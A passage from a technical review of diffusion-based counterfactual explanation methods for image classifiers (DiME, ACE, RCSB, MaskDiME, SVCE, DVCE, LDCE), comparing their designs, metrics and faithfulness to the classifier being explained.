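DiME draws random noise at every step, so repeated runs give different edits. Papers report this variation as *diversity*, a desirable property, but it also hints at which edits were unnecessary. If five runs all flip the classifier and only two add earrings, the classifier didn't need the earrings. The Caen group's follow-up paper on ACE concedes that part of DiME's diversity comes from regions that should not change, such as the background.

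### ACE: an adversarial attack through the filter

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), reversed the arrangement. ACE does not steer the denoising. It runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the pixels, but puts the diffusion model between the image and the classifier. Let $F_\tau(x')$ be the result of adding noise to $x'$ up to step $\tau$ and removing it again. ACE searches for

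$$\arg\min_{x'}\; L_{\text{class}}\big(F_\tau(x');\, y'\big) + \lambda_d\, d(x', x),$$

where $y'$ is the target class and $d$ the distance from the original. If the attack adds invisible noise to $x'$, the filter erases most of it before the classifier sees the image, so the noise gains nothing. Only changes that survive the filter lower the loss. The classifier's weights stay as they are, which makes the method applicable to classifiers that are not robust.

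Here the gradient does pass back through the denoising steps. To limit the computation, ACE uses only 5 steps of a coarse 50-step schedule on CelebA. The attack takes 50 iterations, and the whole procedure needs about 500 runs of the generator, which makes it 3.6 times faster than DiME.

The result is a draft that can contain artefacts, and the filter may also have altered the hair or the background. ACE therefore marks the pixels that differ most from the original, widens the marked area slightly, and redraws the picture with RePaint, a method for filling holes in images. At every denoising step, RePaint overwrites everything outside the marked area with the original image, noised to the level of that step. Inside the area, the generator continues from the draft. The original RePaint also jumps back and repeats each step several times to blend the two parts. The finished image is identical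 to the original outside the marked area.

This second stage is in effect a large undo test. After a second pass through the filter without RePaint, 99.97 percent of the smile edits flipped the classifier. When the original pixels outside the marked area were restored, 99.86 percent still did. The changes to hair and background that ACE removed were evidently not needed to flip the classifier. The test doesn't show which changes inside the marked area were needed. ACE selects pixels by how much they changed, not by whether they affected the classifier, so lipstick added along with a smile would stay even if it had no effect.

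The ACE paper also reports a small experiment testing whether changes seen in its edits affect the classifier in real photographs. Many edits from "young" to "old" included a frown, so the researchers photographed one person before and after frowning, with the same surroundings, and the classifier's prediction changed. Smile edits raised and reddened the cheeks. The classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. These are only a few photographs, but no generator produced or altered them, so they are more convincing evidence about the classifier than any of the paper's scores.

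### Noise level, guidance weight and distance weight

Three settings fix how strong the prior is: the noise level, the guidance weight and the weight on the distance from the original.

The effect of the noise level can be worked out for the two-feature classifier. If the features follow a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, noising and perfect denoising multiply an edit, on average, by the matrix

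$$A = \bar\alpha\,\Sigma\,\big(\bar\alpha\,\Sigma + (1-\bar\alpha)\,I\big)^{-1}.$$

A gradient step through the filter then points along $Aw$ instead of $w$. With almost no noise, $\bar\alpha$ is close to 1, $A$ is close to the identity and the filter does nothing. With heavy noise, $A$ approaches a multiple of $\Sigma$, and the step points along $\Sigma w$, the same direction as the edit under the full covariance prior. The noise level moves the method from one extreme to the other. For the two earlier cases, the classifier that is most sensitive to pixel noise and the classifier that uses only the smile, this gives:

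| Content of the step | No filter | $\bar\alpha = 0.99$ | $\bar\alpha = 0.64$ | $\bar\alpha$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise per unit of mouth movement, weights (1, 5) | 5 | 2.5 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Make-up per unit of smile, weights (1, 0), correlation 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.9 |

In this example, light noising adds almost no make-up but lets through a good deal of invisible noise, and noising heavily enough to remove the invisible noise also adds the make-up. No single noise level avoids both, and a researcher who picks the level by how clean the edits look will tend to pick one that makes such additions. ACE's own attack differs from the calculation by keeping only the sign of each gradient entry, so directions that the filter has weakened regain their full size. This may be one reason its drafts contain artefacts.

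Jeanneret and colleagues tested how DiME's starting step and guidance weight affect its results on faces. Starting from step 50, 60 or 70 flipped 92.4, 97.9 and 99.7 percent of the portraits, while the FID worsened from 20.2 to 20.9 and 23.2 and the pixel distance rose from 0.041 to 0.048. Similarly, raising the guidance weight from 8 to 15 increased flips from 80.1 to 97.7 percent and FID from 22.9 to 25.9. Their explanation is that too strong a gradient introduces noise that the generator does not recognise and turns into artefacts, some of which may happen to influence the classifier. They chose step 60 as the best compromise between flips, image quality and closeness to the original, without including faithfulness among the criteria.

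The distance term has received less attention. In ACE's experiments, the sum of absolute differences ($\ell_1$) gives small, local edits, which suit a localized attribute such as a smile. The Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$) gives broader edits, which may suit age, since age affects the whole face. But choosing the distance this way depends on where the researcher expects the attribute to be, and that expectation is itself a mild prior.

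Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, evaluated the design choices around these settings more systematically. They generated 92,400 images for six trained ImageNet classifiers and one with random weights. The clean-image step proved essential for modern networks. When they gave the classifier the noisy image instead, the share of edits that reached the target class fell from 95 to 37 percent for ConvNeXt and from 90 to 35 percent for Swin, two large and accurate models. The step made no difference for two classifiers whose training had included noisy images. ConvNeXt's rate also fell from 95 to 72 percent when natural pairs such as cheetah and leopard were replaced with mostly unrelated target classes.

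Those runs included a robust helper classifier. Without it, ConvNeXt still assigned the target class to 83 percent of its edits, but four other networks agreed in only 1 to 20 percent of cases. Väth and colleagues conclude that such edits are mostly adversarial examples. So an unconditional diffusion model does not reliably filter out adversarial edits on ImageNet, at least at their settings. But low agreement does not make an edit unfaithful. They read it as a sign that most of these classifiers rely on features with little bearing on the class, which a user would want to know.

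### Realism scores that reward doing nothing

Part of ACE's large gain in scores on CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution set of celebrity portraits, comes from FID's bias towards edits that change little. This bias was especially strong in earlier papers, because they compared the edits with a set that contained the original images.

Jeanneret and colleagues noticed this in their own results and devised the split FID, or sFID. They divide the images into two halves at random, edit one half, compare the edits with the untouched other half, and average over ten such splits. No edit then meets its own original. Lower is better in both columns of each pair:

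| Method | Smile, FID | Smile, sFID | Age, FID | Age, sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 18.7 | 27.8 |
| ACE with $\ell_1$ distance | 3.21 | 20.2 | 5.31 | 21.7 |
| ACE with $\ell_2$ distance | 6.93 | 22.0 | 16.4 | 28.2 |

On smiles, ACE's FID is less than a fifth of DiME's, but its sFID is only about a quarter lower. On age, the $\ell_2$ version of ACE has a better FID than DiME but a slightly worse sFID. Using sFID reduces the advantage of methods that change little but doesn't remove it, because an unedited photograph is still as realistic as any other.

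ImageNet was much harder. With a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the $\ell_1$ version flipped 47 percent of images between zebra and sorrel (a chestnut horse), 77 percent between cheetah and cougar, and 85 percent between Egyptian and Persian cat. The $\ell_2$ version flipped 81, 95 and 97 percent. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the classifier's use of context, since a local edit cannot replace a savannah with a paddock. They add that choosing a target class without knowing anything about the image is unsound.

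The ImageNet tests also report COUT, a score between −1 and 1 that does use the target classifier. It pastes the edited pixels into the original, starting with those that changed most, and tracks the probabilities of the two classes. A high value means that the largest changes are also the ones that move the classifier's output. ACE scored −0.45 and −0.25 for zebras and sorrels, so its largest changes were mostly not the ones that moved the output. Even a high COUT doesn't rule out unnecessary edits, because pixels pasted in after the prediction has changed may not have been needed to change it.

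### Confining the edit to a region

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, object to unconstrained edits. In their leading example, an earlier method turns a jay into a bulbul, another songbird, by changing the head and feathers, but it also changes the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. The classifier's prediction changes to "bulbul", and nobody can tell which change was responsible. Because of confirmation bias, viewers will probably credit the change they expected to matter. If one edit may change only the head and another only the body, we know which region caused each change in the prediction.

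RCSB treats counterfactual generation as a hole-filling task. It keeps everything outside a chosen region fixed and fills the region with realistic content that the classifier assigns to the target class. The generator is an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, a relative of diffusion models that learns to turn images with a hole directly into complete ones. Because it starts from the image with a hole instead of pure noise, the classifier receives an almost complete image at every step, which makes its gradients more useful.

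On about 2,000 images of zebras and sorrels, guidance with the classifier's raw gradient on the half-finished image gave an FID of 46.4. Using a one-step estimate of the clean image instead lowered the FID to 27.5. Smoothing the gradient over successive steps, fixing its scale and starting from a partly noised original rather than an empty hole lowered it further, to 16.1.

RCSB chooses the region automatically by computing a heat map of the pixels that mattered to the original prediction, adding up the values in small square cells, and keeping the highest-scoring cells up to a set share of the image. Editing 10 percent of the image flipped 94.7 percent of the zebras and sorrels, with an FID of 8.0, an sFID of 16.2 and a COUT of 0.74. It flipped every image in the other two pairs. Editing 30 percent with weaker guidance raised flips between zebra and sorrel to 99.7 percent but worsened FID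 to 13.0. Some of the realism of the 10 percent edits must again come from the untouched pixels, but that cannot explain the change in COUT from negative to strongly positive.

In one of their ablations, they kept the target classifier and the way of choosing regions, adapted the guidance scheme, and replaced the bridge with RePaint. The flip rate for zebras and sorrels was 99.3 percent, about the same as before. Similarity to the original, measured with another pretrained network, fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.55. The two generators therefore produced quite different content for the same classifier, and this difference was not detectable from the flip rate.

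### The region as a prior

Whoever picks the region adds another kind of prior. A region constraint rules out every change outside the region, so by design it can omit features that the classifier uses. If a classifier weighs two features equally and the region covers only one of them, the edit shows only that feature, even though an edit confined to the other would be equally successful.

Sobieski and colleagues' results support this reply. They paired images with irregular masks chosen independently of the classifier. Edits confined to masks covering 10 to 20 percent of the image still flipped the classifier's decision for 87.6 to 96.9 percent of images, depending on the pair of classes. With masks covering 20 to 30 percent, the range was 92.2 to 99.6 percent, so almost any sizeable region is enough. In one picture of a cat, tiger colouring on either the paws or the snout was enough to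 make the classifier label it a tiger. A flip proves that some change in the region can alter the classifier's decision, but not that the classifier relied on that region for its original decision.

Choosing the region automatically does not solve the problem, because heat-map methods disagree. Across eleven of them, the flip rate for zebras and sorrels ranged from 86.0 to 98.4 percent and the FID from 7.5 to 15.2. Sobieski and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients as their default because it gave the most balanced scores, a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

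Still, a region is a better kind of prior because it is visible, anyone can state it, and a user can change it and run the method again. None of this is true of the correlations inside a generator. The conference version of the paper notes that ACE and FastDiME also restrict edits to regions, but those regions always depend on the classifier, whereas Sobieski and colleagues allow any region, including one that a user paints by hand. This makes controlled comparisons possible. For the classifier with weights (1, 5), an edit confined to the first feature needs a change of 1 to flip the classifier, and an edit confined to the second needs only 0.2. These sizes are inversely proportional to the weights, so the weights can be recovered from them. On real images, one could likewise compare how large a change each region needs, including regions that ought not to matter.

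The mask does not limit what the generator can change inside the region. For example, it cannot separate lipstick from a smile, because both involve the mouth. Sobieski and colleagues reduce this risk somewhat by using a generator trained on the same images as the classifier. They warn that Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 5 billion images compared with roughly 1 million for an ImageNet classifier, may add attributes that were absent from the classifier's training data.

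### Masks from heat maps and gradients

Later methods mostly try to find the region better or faster. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) criticise ACE for deriving its mask from a finished draft, since the largest differences may lie where the generator was inaccurate. Their method, ECED, first computes a heat map for the original class and keeps only the pixels above a threshold. It then attacks the classifier through a latent diffusion model, which works on compressed images, and sets the gradient to zero outside the mask. The remaining gradient never points against the full one, because their dot product is the squared length of the remaining gradient. The attack can therefore still make progress, but it needs more iterations.

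However, ECED lacks the main advantage of DiME and ACE because its generator is Stable Diffusion with the target class as a text prompt. The mask limits where the image changes, but inside the mask the prompt can add a Persian cat's fur whether or not fur affects the classifier's prediction.

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng et al., 2023) introduces FastDiME, which keeps DiME's unconditional generator but reduces the computation. It replaces the inner denoising runs with the one-step estimate of the clean image, so computation grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of steps. It also masks the edit, using pixel differences from the original, much as ACE does.

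*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the one-step estimate but derives the mask from the classifier. At every denoising step, it computes the classifier's gradient on the current clean estimate and selects the pixels with the largest values, the top 5 percent for smiles and the top 10 percent for age and other tasks. Only these pixels may change in the noisy image, and only a smaller subset of them may change in the clean image that the classifier receives next. Unlike a fixed mask, this mask can follow a mouth as it opens. MaskDiME runs more than 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME.

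In MaskDiME's ablation on CelebA smiles, replacing only DiME's inner runs with the one-step estimate cut the flip rate from 97.2 to 55.2 percent and raised the FID from 3.17 to 95.76. Multiplying the guidance by 8 brought the flip rate to 100 percent, but the FID was still 15.94. Adding the moving masks lowered it to 0.71. ACE's best FID on the same task was almost twice as high, at 1.27, but the sFIDs were closer, at 3.29 for MaskDiME and 3.97 for ACE. On zebras and sorrels, MaskDiME flipped 99.7 percent of images with a COUT of 0.85, while FastDiME flipped 14 percent and DiME none. RCSB's images were still clearly more realistic on that task, with an FID of 8.0 against MaskDiME's 32.5.

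Comparisons across these papers need some caution. For age edits on CelebA with the $\ell_2$ distance, Guo and colleagues report a flip rate of 77.5 percent for ACE, while ACE's own ablation gives 99.35 percent.

MaskDiME has a worse correlation difference than ACE for smiles, 2.41 against 1.56 to 1.73, and Guo and colleagues suggest that its local constraint may be the reason. This is plausible, because an edit confined to the mouth cannot add the eye make-up that goes with smiling in the data. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the classifier uses eye make-up, which the score does not measure.

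A gradient mask selects the regions where the classifier is most sensitive to tiny changes, which are not necessarily the regions its decision is based on. In the example with weights (1, 5), the mask would select the pixel noise and leave out the mouth. Guo and colleagues report that noisy gradients can misplace the mask on datasets with many classes. They also point out that current methods generally have no ground truth, so nobody can confirm that the classifier uses the regions identified as decision-relevant.

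## DVCE and the influence of a robust helper classifier

On ImageNet, guiding an unconditional diffusion model with an ordinary classifier can leave the image looking almost unchanged. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, saw this with Swin, a classifier with no adversarial training. When they tried to turn a ladybug into a weevil, the result looked almost exactly like the original, but Swin gave "weevil" a probability of 99 percent. A ringlet butterfly edited towards "monarch" also hardly changed, and Swin gave "monarch" 47 percent. Swin received the one-step estimate of the clean image, so noisy inputs did not cause the failure. In the conference version, they report the same failure even after averaging the gradient over several altered copies of the image.

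DVCE adds a second, robust classifier whose gradient helps steer the edit. With this helper, the edits show clear features of the target class. But those features may come from the helper, and researchers disagree about how much of a DVCE edit still comes from the target classifier.

### SVCE: explaining a robust classifier directly

The same group in Tübingen had earlier avoided the problem by explaining only robust classifiers. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, used neither a generator nor a helper, so that the edits would reflect the classifier alone. Their method, SVCE, searches the pixels for the image that maximises the probability of the target class $k$ within a fixed budget $\epsilon$:

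$$\max_{x}\; \log p(k \mid x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big(\sum_i |x_i - x_{0,i}|^{1.5}\Big)^{1/1.5} \le \epsilon$$

The exponent 1.5 is a compromise between 1, which concentrates the edit on a few pixels with unnatural colours, and 2, which spreads it over the background. Eighteen machine learning researchers found 38.2 percent of the edits realistic with the exponent 1.5, compared with 33.8 percent for 2 and 23.5 percent for 1.

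The search is an ordinary adversarial attack, so it needs a robust classifier. On a standard ResNet50, the search produced high confidence without adding any class features. The robust ResNet50 for which Boreiko and colleagues generated explanations classifies 57.5 percent of the ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.0 percent for the standard version and 86.6 percent for a large EfficientNet.

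SVCE did reveal faults in the robust model. Edits towards "granny smith", a kind of apple, repeatedly added marks that looked like text. Boreiko and colleagues found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 training images for this class, including 53 from iStockphoto. Editing a coral reef towards "tiger shark" produced a shark, but editing it towards "white shark" produced only a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks show the bars of a diver's cage.

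### How cone projection combines two gradients

DVCE is meant for the more accurate, ordinary classifiers. It adds noise to the image up to step 100 of 200 and removes it again in 100 steps. At each step it shifts the generator's prediction along

$$g = 0.1\,\frac{g_{\text{proj}}}{\lVert g_{\text{proj}}\rVert} \;-\; 0.15\,\frac{\nabla d}{\lVert \nabla d\rVert},$$

where $g_{\text{proj}}$ is the combined gradient of the two classifiers and $d$ the sum of absolute pixel differences from the original. Dividing each gradient by its length lets the same two weights work for different images and classifiers. It also means that a classifier with a weak or meaningless gradient gets steps as large as any other.

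To combine the gradients, DVCE first scales both to length one. Let $v$ be the result for the target classifier and $w$ the result for the helper. If the angle between them is at most 30 degrees, DVCE simply uses $w$. Otherwise it moves $w$ to the edge of a cone of 30 degrees around $v$. It removes the part of $w$ that lies along $v$, scales the remainder to length one, which gives a perpendicular direction $p$, and mixes the two:

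$$u = \cos 30^\circ\, v + \sin 30^\circ\, p \approx 0.866\,v + 0.5\,p$$

The full formula also multiplies $u$ by its inner product with $w$, but the later division by length cancels this factor.

A small step along $u$ raises the target's log-probability at 0.866 of the fastest possible rate. Augustin and colleagues conclude that the projected gradient always favours the target class, but this holds only when the two gradients are less than 120 degrees apart. At larger angles, the inner product is negative and the formula as printed reverses the step. If the gradients are perpendicular, $p$ equals $w$, and the same step also raises the helper's log-probability at half its fastest rate. The target then contributes 75 percent of the direction's squared length and the helper 25 percent, so the target dominates in the formula.

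The angle was a choice, which Augustin and colleagues made by comparing edits for ConvNeXt at angles from 1 to 50 degrees:

| Cone angle | Weight of the target's gradient | Weight of the helper's perpendicular part | Class features in the example edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1.000 | 0.017 | Often missing |
| 15° | 0.966 | 0.259 | Often missing |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.500 | Visible in all |
| 50° | 0.643 | 0.766 | Visible in all |

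DVCE uses an angle of 30 degrees to stay close to the target classifier's gradient while still producing visible features. Between 15 and 30 degrees, the target's weight falls by only a tenth, while the helper's nearly doubles. In the ablation, class features become reliable over this same range, which gives some reason to suspect that the helper supplies them. But the helper may only start a visible change that the target's gradient then develops.

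### A user study of edits made without the cone

Augustin and colleagues asked 20 unpaid volunteers to compare DVCE with SVCE and with an adapted version of Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method that uses the same diffusion model. The volunteers were all researchers in machine learning or related fields, but none worked on counterfactual images. They rated edits of 44 images and could choose several methods or none for each question.

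| Share of images rated as | DVCE | SVCE | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing meaningful features of the target class | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Changed in a subtle but understandable way | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion probably led in realism because its edits failed to show the new class. An edit meant to turn a siamang into a gorilla, for example, left the ape practically unchanged. 80 percent of participants found the result realistic, and 20 percent found it meaningful.

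An automatic score in the same paper handles such cases better than FID or sFID. Augustin and colleagues split the ImageNet classes into two groups, edited images from each group towards similar classes in the other, and compared the edits with real images of the target group. Lower scores are better, and unedited images score 41.5, so a method can't do well by leaving images unchanged. DVCE scored 17.6, SVCE 25.6 and Blended Diffusion 27.9.

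The user study is reasonable evidence that a diffusion model makes edits easier to discern than a search over pixels does. It is not evidence about cone projection, because all three methods explained the same robust ResNet50 and DVCE ran without the cone. DVCE's other experiments usually use this ResNet50 as the helper, so the 62.0 percent describes pictures guided by the helper classifier alone. The study also did not test faithfulness, since the participants judged only the pictures.

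### Removing the target classifier

Farid and colleagues, who proposed a competing method without a helper, argue in an appendix that DVCE's edits mostly reflect the robust classifier. They measured the angle between the two gradients for 100 images at 100 steps each. In 97.73 percent of the pairs it exceeded 60 degrees, so DVCE was almost always projecting. (Their copy of the formula returns the target's gradient inside the cone, where the original returns the helper's, but so few pairs came that close that this should make little difference.)

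The angles show that the helper affects nearly every step, but not that it determines the picture. In a space with one dimension for every pixel value, two random directions are typically within a fraction of a degree of perpendicular, and gradients from two sensible but noisy classifiers could easily be more than 60 degrees apart. Even at 90 degrees, the mixture gives the target classifier more weight than the helper.

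In a more direct test, also in the appendix, Farid and colleagues ran DVCE once as intended and once with the robust classifier alone, and the two sets of pictures looked much the same. Augustin and colleagues had published a similar comparison for the ladybug and the ringlet, where the robust classifier produced visible changes with or without Swin. If removing the target classifier barely changes an explanation, the explanation can hardly be specific to that classifier.

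This is the strongest objection to DVCE, though the evidence consists of selected examples compared by eye. Farid and colleagues report no measure of how similar the pictures were, or how much they would have varied between random seeds. Similar pictures could also be faithful to both classifiers. If both recognise weevils by their long snouts, for example, the edits for both should add a snout. The test would be more conclusive with a target classifier known to use a different feature from the helper.

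### How a smaller part can dominate the picture

The helper's component may dominate the target's despite its smaller weight (0.5 against 0.866). When the generator denoises the image, it removes much of the target's gradient, which is largely noise, but keeps the helper's, which resembles object features. This explanation is inferred from the results, and neither paper tests it directly.

Suppose the earlier classifier, with weights of 1 on the mouth and 5 on faint pixel noise, ignores a third feature, the eyes, while the helper uses only the eyes. The two gradients are then perpendicular, and the combined step is 0.17 on the mouth, 0.85 on the noise and 0.5 on the eyes. As before, heavy denoising scales each change by its feature's variance, here 1 for the mouth and the eyes and 0.01 for the noise. This leaves 0.17 on the mouth, 0.008 on the noise and 0.5 on the eyes. The eyes change almost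 three times as much as the mouth, though they have no effect on the target classifier's score. Undoing the change to the eyes would reveal this, because the score would stay the same.

Changes in the gradient's direction from step to step could have a similar effect. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, compared the gradients of two networks that recognise female faces in CelebA, one trained on clean images and one on images with diffusion noise. The gradient of the network trained on clean images changed much more between neighbouring noise levels. Using the one-step estimate of the clean image made it steadier, but still less steady than the noise-trained network's.

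Suppose the target's gradient points in an unrelated direction at each of DVCE's 100 steps, while the helper's always points the same way. The target's steps largely cancel and cover only about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ step lengths, while the helper's add up to 100. With the weights from the cone, the target moves the image by $0.866 \times 10 \approx 8.7$ step lengths and the helper by $0.5 \times 100 = 50$. Real gradients lie somewhere between these extremes.

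The ladybug example complicates this account because Swin's confidence reached 99 percent without a visible change. The denoising must therefore have left some of the target's invisible noise in place. The same could happen with the helper present. The noise might change the classification while the helper adds the visible weevil, and a viewer would wrongly attribute the new classification to the weevil. Farid and colleagues measured a DVCE flip rate of 84.0 percent for an ordinary ResNet50 on ImageNet, which would include any such cases.

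### A target classifier with random weights

Väth and colleagues ran DVCE with an untrained target, a version of the network AlexNet with random weights. Its gradients contain no information about leopards or volcanoes, so any features of these classes must come from elsewhere. They then asked other networks to classify the edits. The table sets the results beside those for ConvNeXt and gives the share of edits that each judge assigned to the target class:

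| Judge | Random target, no helper | Random target, with helper | ConvNeXt target, no helper | ConvNeXt target, with helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robust helper itself | 1% | 21% | 1% | 28% |
| AlexNet (trained) | 4% | 23% | 6% | 36% |
| A UNet trained on noisy images | 1% | 22% | 5% | 40% |
| Swin | 0% | 14% | 20% | 54% |

With the random target, adding the helper raised the share from almost zero to between 14 and 23 percent. The helper can therefore put recognisable class features into an image without the target contributing anything useful. This also fits the inference about denoising, since the target's part of the gradient was certainly noise here.

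Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every edit that the target classifier does not assign to the target class. The random network assigned none of its edits to that class, so this rule would have removed them all. The rule offers less protection with a trained classifier, because invisible noise can change its prediction to the target class, and the edit then passes even if the helper produced the visible changes.

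The ConvNeXt results are more favourable to DVCE. Swin assigned 20 percent of the edits to the target class with ConvNeXt alone, 14 percent with the helper and a random network, and 54 percent with the helper and ConvNeXt. If only the helper mattered, ConvNeXt with the helper should have done no better than the random network with the helper. Perhaps ConvNeXt's gradient becomes more useful once the helper has begun a visible change.

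However, Swin and ConvNeXt are both large modern networks, and some of their agreement may come from sensitivity to the same invisible noise. The robust helper is less sensitive to such noise, and it assigned 28 percent of the ConvNeXt edits and 21 percent of the random network's edits to the target class. The results also varied between the six starting classes, with standard deviations of up to 23 percentage points for the edits made with the helper. The 7-point difference is therefore too small to interpret, but the 40-point difference between 14 and 54 percent is probably large enough.

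The helper can also lower the flip rate. For SimCLR, a network that learned its features without labels, the rate rose from 45 to 57 percent when Väth and colleagues removed the helper. They suspect that the gradients of SimCLR and the helper often conflicted, so combining them did not give a useful direction.

### Replacing the helper

Augustin and colleagues had tested the helper's influence differently, by combining three ordinary target classifiers with three robust helpers (a ResNet50 and two transformers) and editing two starting images with each combination. For a given target, changing the helper altered the edits about as much as changing the random seed did.

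This suggests that the peculiarities of a single helper matter little, but it leaves open whether robust classifiers have a common influence on the edits. All three helpers were ImageNet classifiers with the same kind of robustness training, so they may well have learned similar features. In the example with the eyes, switching to another helper that also uses the eyes would not change the edit.

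Robust classifiers seem to share at least one bias, towards shape over texture. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) generated images for which a robust transformer gave a class a high probability and an ordinary transformer gave it a low one. The images kept the shape of the object but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces with little texture. A helper with this bias could add shapes to an edit for a target classifier that relies mainly on texture, and replacing the helper with another robust model would not reveal the error.

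The comparison also needs a second version that keeps the helper fixed and changes the target classifier. The published edits for Swin, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet differ in details, but Augustin and colleagues don't measure whether those differences are larger than the ones that come from changing the random seed.

### Shortcuts that appear for only some classifiers

The better evidence for DVCE comes from the shortcuts previously found with SVCE. When Augustin and colleagues edited images towards "granny smith" for the robust ResNet50, text appeared again, but no text was visible when they explained Swin and ConvNeXt with the same ResNet50 as the helper. If the helper alone determined the edits, text should have appeared for all three classifiers.

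So the choice of target can affect which of the helper's features appear in the picture. But Swin and ConvNeXt may still respond to watermarks that don't appear. The cone gives the helper's part only half the weight it has when the robust model is used alone, and a faint feature such as lettering may need the full weight to form. The angle ablation shows that class features can disappear for this reason.

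Boreiko and colleagues had also found the shortcut in non-robust models. They pasted a simulated iStockphoto watermark onto the test images and measured the precision for "granny smith", the share of images classified as granny smiths that really were granny smiths. It fell from 61.1 to 43.8 percent for the robust ResNet50, from 90.3 to 53.2 percent for the standard one, and from 90.3 to 68.3 percent for EfficientNet-B7. Since ordinary classifiers can respond to the watermark, the edits for Swin and ConvNeXt, which contain no such text, could be omitting a feature that these networks use. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training on a larger version of ImageNet may have weakened the shortcut in these two networks, but say this needs closer study.

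Running Swin and ConvNeXt on test images with the watermark pasted on would answer the question. An edit towards "granny smith" for EfficientNet-B7 would also be useful, because Augustin and colleagues explain this network elsewhere in the paper and the watermark's effect on it was already known. Their granny smith examples cover only the other three classifiers.

The remaining shortcuts are less informative about the helper. Edits towards "white shark" added cages, and edits towards "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up for photos, added human hands and faces. Both shortcuts appeared with the robust model and in some of the edits for Swin and ConvNeXt. Edits towards "bee" added flowers instead of bees, and edits towards "tiger cat" added tiger faces, to varying degrees for all three classifiers. These features reflect faults in the training data, which all the classifiers share. But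 when the helper and the target may both have learned a shortcut, its appearance in an edit cannot show that the target uses it.

### Working without a helper

Augustin and colleagues described the reliance on a robust model as a limitation and suggested looking for another way to clean up the target classifier's gradient. Vaeth and colleagues tried a running average that gives each new gradient a weight of 1 percent. Over the first half of the noise levels, this made the ordinary classifier's gradient about as steady as the noise-trained network's. Much of that steadiness comes from the averaging itself, because the average moves only a hundredth of the way towards each new gradient. A steady gradient can still point towards unrecognisable features. The approach has the advantage that all the guidance comes from the classifier under study, but Vaeth and colleagues used it to generate new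 images, not to edit existing ones.

In *DiG-IN*, the Tübingen group dropped the robust helper and used Stable Diffusion instead. The search starts from an image that the generator has already edited using the name of the target class. They note that this first edit often gets low confidence from the target classifier and changes more than necessary, so they then optimise it for confidence and closeness to the original. A second classifier no longer influences the result, but the generator is now conditioned on the target class.

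## Generators that already know the target class: LDCE, TIME and later methods

The smiles in DiME's edits must come largely from the classifier, because DiME's unconditional generator rarely produces smiles unaided. This reasoning does not apply to a conditional generator, which can draw a smile or a weevil without any classifier. Augustin and colleagues criticised an earlier method for this reason, arguing that information about the target class should ideally come only from the classifier and that a conditional GAN might introduce a bias. Kelly and colleagues later complained more broadly that such methods explain one black box with another.

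Conditional generators still became popular because they are convenient. Stable Diffusion, for example, is public, covers most everyday subjects and needs no training on the classifier's data, which may be private. Most methods that use such generators still take information from the target classifier, either a gradient or only a mask or a set of labels. One recent method takes no information from it.

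### LDCE: the generator as a filter for the classifier's gradient

Latent diffusion counterfactual explanations (LDCE), a method from Farid and colleagues, uses an encoder to compress the image into a code. A diffusion model adds noise to the code and removes it again, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The diffusion model can then work mainly on the picture's content, while the decoder fills in the fine detail. The LDCE-cls version uses a generator trained on ImageNet with class labels, and the LDCE-txt version uses Stable Diffusion with a prompt such as "a photo of a weevil".

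At each denoising step, the generator predicts the noise twice, once without the class ($\epsilon_u$) and once with it ($\epsilon_c$). LDCE uses $\epsilon_u$ to estimate the clean image, which the target classifier then scores. It backpropagates the classifier's loss through the decoder and the generator to get the gradient with respect to the noisy code. LDCE compares this gradient with $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u$, which is, up to a known factor, the gradient of the generator's implicit classifier for the same class.

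LDCE compares the two gradients separately at each location of the code. If the angle between them is larger than a threshold $\gamma$, it sets the target classifier's gradient at that location to zero. Farid and colleagues call this *consensus guidance*. With $g$ for what remains of the classifier's gradient and $h$ for the gradient of the distance from the original, the sampler uses the noise prediction

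$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_u + \eta\,\lVert\epsilon_c\rVert\left(\lambda_c\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert} + \lambda_d\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\right).$$

They chose the threshold by hand, using 10 to 20 examples per dataset. It is 45 degrees for LDCE-cls and 45 to 55 degrees for LDCE-txt, depending on the dataset. Comparing the two gradients as a whole would rarely work, because gradients with so many entries are nearly always close to perpendicular.

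The best argument for this design is that the generator's class direction is never added to the edit. Blocked locations receive zero, and $\epsilon_c$ otherwise contributes only its length, which sets the step size. DVCE adds the robust helper's gradient to the edit, which is why Farid and colleagues consider its images confounded. If the target classifier's gradient is zero everywhere except at the mouth, LDCE's class term cannot add earrings, but the unconditional part of the generator still can, as in DiME.

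### What passes the filter

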